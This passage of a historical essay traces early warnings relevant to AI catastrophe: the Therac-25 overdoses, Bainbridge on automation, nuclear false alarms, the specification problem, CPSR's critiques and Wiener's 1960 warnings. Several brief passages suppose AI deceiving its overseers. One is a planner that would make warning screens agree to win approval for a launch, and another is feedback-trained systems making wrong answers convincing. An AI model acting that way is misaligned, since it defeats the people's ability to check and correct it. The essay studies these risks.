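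Leveson and Turner (1993) also wrote, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as omitting a situation the system might meet, rather than from coding errors. They gave no count to support this, but other specialists were familiar with the idea. Rushby (1993) began the abstract of *Critical System Properties*, a survey paid for by NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory, by noting that even the correct operation of a computer can have serious consequences if its requirements are flawed.

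### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. For tumours near the surface, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then made the X-ray dose even. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get an enormous dose.

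Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL chose to leave some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for many of the same checks.

Hospitals and clinics installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single dose is about 200 rads. The table gives the dose estimates that Leveson and Turner collected.

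| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | serious hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | no figure | skin grafts and a minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | paralysis; died five months later |
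| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 in a reconstruction | died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | died in April, already terminally ill |

Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses, and complications of the overdose contributed to the death of the last Yakima patient.

Investigators understood the Tyler accidents best. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, an easy mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key a few times and turned on the beam. Leveson and Turner reconstructed what the software did:

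1. One part of the program read the original entry, and began setting up the strong beam for X-rays.
2. It then set several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. It should have looked for corrections throughout that time, but because of a programming error it looked only during the first of several delays. The operator made her correction after that.
4. Another part of the program, which controlled the turntable, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

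The screen showed the treatment the operator wanted, but the machine combined the X-ray beam with the electron equipment. This kind of error is called a race condition because the result depends on which part of a program reaches shared data first.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It showed a dose of only 6 units out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed a key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he tried to get off the table. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

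AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine but could not reproduce the fault. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. They found that it happened only when someone edited the prescription quickly.

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. During each setup, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass, as Leveson and Turner explain. The operator happened to press a button just when the counter was at zero, and the software skipped the check.

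Neither program did what its author intended, so these errors were breakdowns. Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. The most famous case in software safety is therefore a poor example of Leveson's argument that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements.

The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, illustrates Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the whole system. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that new students kept blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. Leveson and Turner report that he traced this to the same programming error that had killed the Therac-25 patients in Tyler. The students set off the error by making many mistakes and correcting them in odd ways, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew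 fuses.

The comparison also counts against a strong reading of Perrow. A simple safeguard that worked independently of the software prevented the accident, and AECL eventually added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 too. Perrow's warning applies better to safeguards that depend on the system they are supposed to protect. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups companies still used.

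### Trusting a good record

AECL had poor reasons for thinking the machine was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

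This claim misled the staff at Yakima. In December 1985, a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip, and the staff did not believe that such a safe machine could have caused it. Leveson and Turner describe how the staff learned that she slept with a heating pad and x-rayed it to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but the wires did not match.

Leveson wrote in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL had mistaken this reliability for safety. The Tyler hospital alone had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. But if n independent trials produce no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If each patient counts as one trial, 500 patients without a serious accident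 are consistent with a risk as high as 3/500, or about one serious accident for every 167 patients.

The trials were not alike either, because the Tyler operator had become a faster typist with practice and the error appeared only when somebody typed fast. Some of the good record may have come from a time when she was too slow to trigger it. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Hibbard's proposal when he argued that a machine that behaves well while it is weak may behave very differently once it is powerful. In Tyler the change was in the operator rather than the machine, but in both cases people trusted a record from conditions that no longer held.

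### Bainbridge on the operator

Leveson and Turner complained that AECL gave operators no independent way to notice an overdose. Ten years earlier, Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of automated systems would have trouble even with good equipment. The paper is about four pages long and mainly covers chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

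A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, such as taking over when something unexpected goes wrong. But physical skills and knowledge of how a process behaves fade without practice, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of only watching a machine. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

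Monitoring an automated system is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Having them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

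Bainbridge argued that companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no good basis for judging the results either. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

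Her remedies included practice on simulators, a short period of manual control in every shift, and systems that fail obviously. She also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that happen within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

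People now have much the same worries about supervising AI. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. The comparison works well for attention and lost skills. A person who approves an AI agent's work all day will probably get less practice at doing that work and become worse at judging it. But the computer Bainbridge described follows rules that people wrote, and it doesn't influence the person who checks it. Closer attention from the reviewer may not be enough for the systems that learned from human feedback to make wrong answers more convincing.

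### How the works do on the four tests

| Work | Is the system AI? | Does the harm come from its objective? | Is the harm global? | Does the author join all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow, *Normal Accidents* | no | no | possibly | no |
| Leveson on requirements | only on the widest definition | yes, if a written requirement counts as an objective | no | no |
| Leveson and Turner on the Therac-25 | only on the widest definition | no | no | no |
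| Bainbridge | only on the widest definition | no | no | no |

Perrow comes closest on scale. *Book Review*, a review of *Normal Accidents*, quotes his description of systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or shorten the lives of "thousands or millions more". But it also points out that he left out the main harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is spread out and happens by design. He therefore excluded the kind of harm that the second test covers.

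None of these works meets the strict definition or contradicts Yudkowsky's statement about the technical literature. But Leveson's argument about requirements meets the middle definition, because it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a reactor controller. In Merton's terms, it is an anticipation of the specification problem. Yudkowsky could have cited it on that problem, though he would still have had to explain why the harm might be global.

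Bainbridge's paper does not meet even the middle definition, because it isn't about wrong objectives. This seems to be a weakness of the definition. An account of AI catastrophe has to explain both why a machine would do harm and why people would fail to stop it, and Bainbridge explained the second well. Her argument gets stronger as machines improve, since a more capable computer is harder to check and gives its operator less practice.

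Leveson's warning about false confidence anticipates later arguments about AI catastrophe less closely. She explained why a good record can mislead people, but not why a machine might behave well only until it could do otherwise.

The idea of a machine that resists correction is missing. Leveson and Turner wrote that the Therac-25's software "lied" to the operators, but they put the word in quotation marks and meant only that the display showed a low dose because the instruments could not measure a high one. The resistance to repairs came from people, not the software. Canadian officials asked AECL to make the machine shut down completely after certain malfunctions, but the company only reduced the number of times an operator could press the key to continue, from five to three. After American regulators declared the machine defective in May 1986, AECL took more than fourteen months and five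 revisions to produce its final plan for fixing it.

The three authors also did not consider machines too capable for people to understand. Bainbridge came closest when she described a computer that makes decisions too fast for its operator to check. But people had written the computer's rules and could study them afterwards at their own pace. Her advice to make the computer use methods that operators can follow assumes that such methods exist and work well enough.

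## Computers in nuclear warning and command

The machines that Leveson and Bainbridge described could kill patients or factory workers. By the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union also depended on computers to detect a nuclear attack, and acting on a false alarm would have caused global harm. Writing about this danger is therefore the most likely place to find work that Yudkowsky overlooked.

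*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) covers the subject at length and has more than 140 references. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published it in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing. He opened by asking how far people can write their intentions into a computer system so that it does what they want in all circumstances. He used "reliability" more broadly than Leveson did, to cover what the designers intended and even what they should have intended, "had we only known". His question is therefore largely about the specification problem.

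### A moonrise, a test tape and a failed chip

American satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch. A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), under a mountain in Colorado, collected the data and sent it to other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command headquarters near Omaha.

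On 5 October 1960, the warning system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act. According to *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), officers rejected the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a book that cited newspaper reports, so some details may be wrong.

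On 9 November 1979, somebody loaded a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was connected by mistake to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. Borning attributed the alert to human error, but Smith added that the computer had gone into service automatically when the main one developed a problem. If Smith was right, a backup helped cause the alert, as we would expect from Perrow's theory.

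The best-documented case began at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later, they showed more. NORAD told the command by telephone that NORAD had detected no launches. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. About 100 bomber crews were ordered to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii.

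The senior duty officers at the three posts conferred. They doubted the attack because NORAD had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different information. The alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the system as it was, hoping the fault would recur. The fault recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

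Investigators traced both alerts to one failed chip in a computer that relayed messages from NORAD. To test the lines, the computer constantly sent messages formatted like attack warnings, but with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. The system used none of the standard methods for detecting such errors, so Borning blamed bad design as well as the chip.

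The failed chip that caused the alerts of June 1980 closely resembles one of the invented false alarms, in which a chip shows 200 missiles. The moonrise that caused the 1960 alert closely resembles another, which involves a rule about 50 objects. A better chip would have prevented the 1980 alerts but not the 1960 one.

Borning agreed with most people who had reviewed the alerts of 1979 and 1980 that the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles. Human judgment was part of the procedure, and officers had enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. They also needed independent systems, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. His conclusion applies only to the United States, because he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways.

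### Two arsenals as one system

Borning was more worried about several errors occurring together during a crisis. When one side's bombers start their engines, the other side may notice and raise its own alert, which the first side may then notice. He therefore treated the two arsenals as a single system. In calm times, that system probably had enough human checks to absorb an error or two. An error would be most dangerous in a crisis, when officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error. Each side would also react more strongly to the other, making the arsenals more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms.

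Borning cites an incident from a book by Paul Bracken in which unrelated errors looked like a pattern. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, an American headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

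People made these mistakes without much help from computers. Borning worried that the armed forces were starting to use computers to merge reports from many sources into one picture, because there was too much information for people to combine by hand. That would leave people less time to check whether the picture was right.

Borning argued that testing could not remove the danger, because nobody can be confident in a complex system until people have used it for some time under real conditions. For a nuclear command system, those conditions include severe international crises, which would be far too dangerous to create as tests. The American warning procedure had three levels of conference, and nobody had ever called the highest one, which brings in the president.

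### Launch-on-warning

Under a policy of launch-on-warning, a country fires its nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb any attack and retaliate only when it is certain that one has taken place.

Governments considered launch-on-warning because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. A country that waited might lose its land-based missiles. Half the warheads from American Titan II missiles could be expected to land within 1,300 metres of their targets, compared with 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III. Neither superpower had formally adopted launch-on-warning, but Borning found that both seemed to keep it as an option. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that American forces were already "operationally geared" for it.

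A government would probably activate the policy only in a crisis. Borning thought this amounted to admitting that the warning system was not reliable enough for everyday use, then depending on it when caution was most needed.

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a more careful version. If satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 missiles unarmed, then send a secret code to arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that random signals would almost never match the codes. Even if the missiles received 1,000 signals a minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

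Borning called the calculation correct in a narrow sense but "most misleading", because it left out everything else that might go wrong. The Soviet Union might see 50 missiles coming and retaliate without waiting to learn whether they were armed. Garwin's plan also relied on one kind of sensor instead of two.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each give one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times. The two alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years, whereas a country that relied on satellites alone would have a false alarm every year. Garwin wanted several satellites to agree, which would guard against a fault in one of them but not against an event that they would all register as a missile launch.

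Blair proposed nearly the opposite policy, under which the United States would wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Missiles on submarines would probably survive that long, but it was less clear that anybody could still send the submarines an order.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Some computer scientists hoped to make such systems safe through program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, told a 1985 congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest that people should not feel safer just because the programs that controlled automatic launches had been proved correct.

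Smith described what goes into such a proof:

1. The designers form a model of the part of the world that matters to the system. It has to leave most things out, or it would be too complicated to use.
2. They write a specification, which states in terms of the model what the program should achieve.
3. They write the program, which states in terms of the same model how to achieve it.
4. The proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

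The proof does not test whether the model fits the world. If the designers forgot the moon, both the specification and the program will omit it, and the program can still match the specification perfectly. Smith wrote that logicians had a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. He thought "relative consistency" would be a more honest name for what such proofs establish.

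Simulations have the same weakness, because programmers also build them from a model. A simulated attack tests a warning system only against the events its designers imagined.

One of Smith's examples is a program that factors a number C. Its specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14, which satisfy the specification. The programmer then adds that neither number may be 1, but the program could still return −1 and −14.

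Ordinary objects are no easier to specify. A buyer might ask for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, and would also assume that it weighs less than a ton and doesn't throw out its contents when somebody opens the door. People fill such gaps with common sense, which computer programs of the time lacked.

The moonrise and the factoring program illustrate different problems, and the difference matters for AI catastrophe. The warning system misinterpreted the moonrise. A more intelligent machine would probably recognize the moon, so such errors should become rarer as machines improve, although Smith warned that there would "always be another moon-rise". The factoring program met its specification, but the specification was bad, and a more capable program could satisfy it faster. Smith did not draw this distinction, but the factoring example, though harmless, clearly illustrates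 the specification problem.

Smith also considered a proposal to build responsibility and morality into the computers if people could not test such systems properly, which resembles Yudkowsky's later idea of Friendly AI. He did not think this was impossible in principle, but he replied that people do not know what makes them responsible, and that AI was as far from this goal as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon. Even a responsible machine would reason from an incomplete model and sometimes be wrong, as people are. He suggested using treaties to slow weapons down, since neither people nor machines could make such decisions reliably in seconds.

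### Plans for computers that decide

Smith was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) is a history of CPSR based on its archives and interviews with former members. Members disagreed over whether to call military computing wrong or only to show that it would not work. Smith favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computers, because they drew on members' professional knowledge.

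In 1983, the Strategic Computing Plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave critics of military computing a suitable target. It proposed spending $600 million over five years on new computers and AI for military use. The army would get self-driving vehicles, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system that forecast events in battle and suggested what to do.

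Smith and two other members, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman, published a critique in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. In their summary of DARPA's reasoning, battles had become too fast and complex for commanders to manage without computers, but existing computers could not cope with unpredictable events, so the armed forces needed more intelligent ones.

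In the plan, DARPA expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems, although it also expected the factors affecting decisions to be very unpredictable.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman agreed that people could not make reliable decisions under these conditions, but saw no reason to think that AI could. Somebody giving a friend directions doesn't mention every possible fallen tree or flat tire, because the friend will know what to do. The three doubted that programmers could write down the knowledge people use in such cases, because nobody can list all of it in advance. Without that knowledge, an AI system might react strangely to any event its designers had not foreseen. In earlier false alarms, people with common sense had always had time to step in. The three feared that the plan would remove those people while giving the public a false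 sense of security.

They quoted a newspaper report of a 1984 Senate hearing on weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles just after launch. Officials conceded that a computer might have to make the decision to fire. When a senator asked what would happen if the president made a mistake that provoked a Soviet attack, DARPA's director replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

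The critique connects AI with the destruction of two countries, which the critics thought could happen in less than an hour. Edmund Berkeley, the editor of Computers and People, warned in a separate note that a nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it would leave "zero people". His note, which invited articles on computers and nuclear weapons, was about computers in general and did not mention AI.

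The hearing concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence against ballistic missiles. To hit missiles while their engines were still burning, the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of a launch. A study for the Defense Department estimated that it would need 6 to 10 million lines of software, but Smith noted that computer scientists could prove programs correct only if they were no more than several hundred lines long.

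David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, was on the government's advisory panel for the project. Finn and DuPont report that he did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research, but resigned in 1985 because he thought the project could not achieve its goals. In his resignation letter he complained that the money had dazzled the panel, and that some members were delighted to have endless technical problems to work on. He then wrote a series of reports on why the software would fail, which CPSR circulated. He argued that nobody could trust the system, rather than that its software would pursue the wrong goal.

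Borning described two ways the missile defense system might fail. It might let missiles through, which would be disastrous if the government had planned on the assumption that they were harmless. It might also respond to a false alarm and set off alerts and counter-alerts on both sides. The project's director suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, but Borning objected that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accident.

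### What the other side said

The critics' opponents published replies. Another group advising the Defense Department agreed that software was the project's main problem, but recommended a decentralised system in which each battle station would work largely on its own. Borning answered that each station would then have to do the whole system's job, so its software would be no simpler. The stations would also still affect one another, since a warhead destroyed by one could confuse another's sensors.

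DARPA's director also answered the critique of the Strategic Computing Plan, and Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at the Xerox centre where CPSR began, published a more favourable assessment. Finn and DuPont write that supporters like Stefik saw a chance to change computer science research for generations. That was a reason to want the programme, but it doesn't address the objection to using its results to control nuclear weapons.

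John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI, wrote in a draft letter dated 31 July 1985 that scientists who called reliable missile-defence software impossible were speaking "beyond their competence" to support a political cause. He also complained that their arguments about computing were general.

It is hard to call Parnas incompetent, since he was on the advisory panel because of his expertise. McCarthy's point about generality was better. The critics argued that people could not trust any system of that size without testing it in use, but this doesn't show how likely a particular system is to fail.

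The space shuttle provides some evidence for both sides. Its software had very few errors in flight, which shows that careful engineers can write complex programs that work. But a software fault delayed the first launch, even though the shuttle had four main computers running the same program and a fifth as a backup. Borning reported that a correction to an earlier fault had left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise at startup. The engineers could stop and fix this on the ground, but a missile defence would face its first full test during a nuclear attack.

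McCarthy's earlier note *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), an unfinished text in a file dated 6 December, proposes an organisation with that name, more than two years after the existing group had chosen it. He may have meant his proposal as a rival or as a joke. He thought that computer professionals had a responsibility to find ways for computers to improve society, and his first example was a database that would expose people with fake medical and legal degrees. The note does not mention nuclear war, so it does not answer the critics' arguments, but it suggests that he thought the neglect of useful applications deserved more attention.

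### From nuclear war to civil liberties

CPSR later moved some way towards McCarthy's view. Finn and DuPont describe how it went from trying to limit the use of computers to often arguing for more of it, provided that companies and governments respected the public interest.

Membership in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) peaked at 3,100 in 1988 and 1989, just as the Cold War was ending and nuclear war began to seem less likely. Many founding members became less active, foundation grants largely stopped, and CPSR nearly ran out of money to pay its staff. In 1990, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom and privacy online, gave CPSR $275,000, the largest single donation in its history, to be used only for work on civil liberties.

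Some founders objected. Terry Winograd, a former president, complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were legal and social, not technical. Ornstein did not think expertise in computers qualified CPSR to comment on most of these questions. By 1991, membership had fallen to 2,100. CPSR continued until 2013, and some of the privacy groups it helped create are still active.

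The change of subject had little to do with whether the earlier arguments were right. Specifications were no easier to write after the Cold War ended, although a false alarm had become less likely to start a war. Anyone who looked up CPSR in 2006 would have found an organisation better known for its work on privacy than for its criticism of military AI.

### Leveson on AI in nuclear command

Leveson returned to the older subject after the period that Yudkowsky's statement covers. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argued that nuclear command systems should not use AI at all, because engineers cannot show that it is trustworthy enough and will not be able to in the foreseeable future. She thought people wanted to use it mainly because it was "sexy" and because those who did not understand it expected miracles.

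She gave little argument for this conclusion about AI. Her case against complex software was more detailed and started from her older argument that accidents can happen without any part failing. Her new example was the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its software, working as specified, treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines.

Leveson explained such accidents much as Smith explained the moonrise. Any controller, human or machine, needs a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. Unlike Smith, she offered a method for finding these mismatches. Engineers list the commands a system can give, work out when each would be dangerous, and then look for ways this could happen.

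In 2005, engineers used the method to look for ways the American missile defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson could not publish the real design, so she gave examples from a fictional version. In one, the software sends a command that enables firing, then detects that the target is friendly and sends another command to cancel the first. The commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed, the cancellation may arrive before it and the launch station will remain ready to fire. The method can find dangers that testing would miss, but people must still think of the circumstances, which was the difficulty Borning and Smith originally raised.

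Leveson and Borning disagreed about why false alarms had not led to disaster. Leveson mostly credited very conservative engineering, especially simple mechanical devices that prevented accidental detonation. Borning credited the people who judged the warnings, and he described NORAD's computers as badly out of date. Both may be right, because Leveson's best examples are about the weapons and Borning's are about the warning system. But a false alarm could start a war without any accidental detonation, since officers would deliberately fire missiles that worked as designed. As with the near misses that Sagan studied, the absence of a war doesn't show which safeguard mattered most.

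### Applying the four tests

| Work | Is the system AI? | Does the harm come from its objective? | Is the harm global? | Does the author join all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borning | only on the widest definition, except for planned weapons | for the moonrise, if a written rule counts as an objective | yes | briefly |
| Smith | only on the widest definition | yes, if a specification counts as an objective | yes | only on the widest definition of AI |
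| Ornstein, Smith and Suchman | yes | no | yes | no |
| Parnas on missile defence | only on the widest definition | no | possibly | no |

Borning comes closest to meeting the strict definition, but he meets it only if a written rule counts as an objective. He noted that DARPA planned to use some of its AI systems in nuclear war, and argued that a battle-management system would probably give useful answers only in situations its designers had anticipated. This connects AI, a faulty specification and nuclear war, but it takes up only a few sentences of a long article.

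Borning's and Smith's works both meet the middle definition. Both men argued that a machine can do enormous harm while following its specification, and Smith explicitly extended the argument to machines far beyond those of his time. In Merton's terms, both works are anticipations of the specification problem.

The critique by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman is the hardest to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wording, which covers any global catastrophic risk from AI. They discussed such a risk in a leading computing magazine 21 years before his draft. He could fairly reply that an assessment of a government plan is not technical literature, and that Borning's article is more technical but mostly not about AI. Even so, his statement holds only if it is read narrowly.

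These writers had also read one another, which Yudkowsky said was not true of the papers he found. Borning used the same term as Smith, "relative consistency", cited CPSR's assessment of the Strategic Computing Plan and the replies to it, and thanked Parnas and Smith's co-author Ornstein for their help. A shorter version of Borning's article also cited Perrow and Leveson. This was a small literature with its own critics, and a reader who found one of these works could easily have found others.

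Writing on nuclear warning computers would not have told a reader what to do about a machine that works against the people in charge of it. Borning and the critics of the Strategic Computing Plan relied on officers having time to doubt what a computer showed them. On 3 June 1980, officers had good reason to doubt the warning because the numbers made no sense and the screens at different posts disagreed. An AI planner working to get their approval for a launch would make the screens agree.

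## Cybernetics and control theory

A feedback controller measures the thing it controls, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off again when it reaches 20. Nobody has to predict the weather, because the thermostat responds to a cold night in the same way as to an open window. But the correction has to come in time. Somebody who turns a shower tap and feels the change only ten seconds later will usually turn it too far, then too far back. The controller also works towards whatever target it is given, so a thermostat set to 40 by mistake will overheat the room.

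In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name "cybernetics" to the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1960, he argued that machines that could learn could cause disaster if people corrected them too late or gave them the wrong target. Control engineers worked out the mathematics of such targets over the next few years but did not connect it with his warning.

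### Machines that outplay their makers

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, by completely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

Wiener's evidence came from machines that played checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then chooses the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews past games periodically and adjusts the weights to fit the winning ones. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy at the end of a game because it used the same strategy throughout.

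Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand everything such a machine did, but he worried about the delay. Machines act much faster than people, so we may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this problem requires only that a machine be faster than people at its task, not more intelligent.

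An off switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. In another of Wiener's examples, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. Bostrom's paperclip factory is much like this example, but on a larger scale.

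Wiener also used stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener expected similar results wherever people and machines worked together without fully communicating the purpose. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

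His most serious example was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button. The machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before enough of them had happened. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and the rules of the game would define victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine would probably find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

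This passage passes all four tests. The machine learns, so it is AI on any reasonable definition. The harm comes from the objective in the rules of the game, not from a malfunction. Wiener mentioned only national survival in that sentence, but he had just described a war that could wipe out humanity. He also stated the connection explicitly.

The passage is only a paragraph long, but it is better evidence against Yudkowsky's statement than most later works. It appeared in a leading scientific journal more than 45 years before his draft, and in it Wiener explains why a machine would do harm, which Turing had not done. A search for "artificial intelligence" could easily have missed it because Wiener did not use the term, and Muehlhauser's timeline omits it. But the article is four pages long and contains no mathematics, so Yudkowsky may instead have found it and counted it among the brief,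 non-technical papers he mentioned.

Wiener's account has gaps too. He compared intelligent machines to slaves and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", the paradox Versenyi later started from. But a slave has wishes of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. In his other examples, people correct the machine too late, but it does not resist.

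Wiener offered little practical advice. He thought that our understanding of machines should develop as fast as their performance, and that we should use our imagination to work out where new powers might lead. He returned to the subject in a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" where we lie while robot slaves wait on us.

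### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program of the time, disagreed with Wiener about what such programs showed. In a refutation published in *Science* on 16 September 1960, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History reproduces these passages in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*.

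Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will, but Wiener's main examples, such as the bottle factory that bankrupts its owner, don't require one. His objection works better against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, and against his remark that machines were coming closer to dominating humanity, as Butler had predicted. Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would try to dominate anyone.

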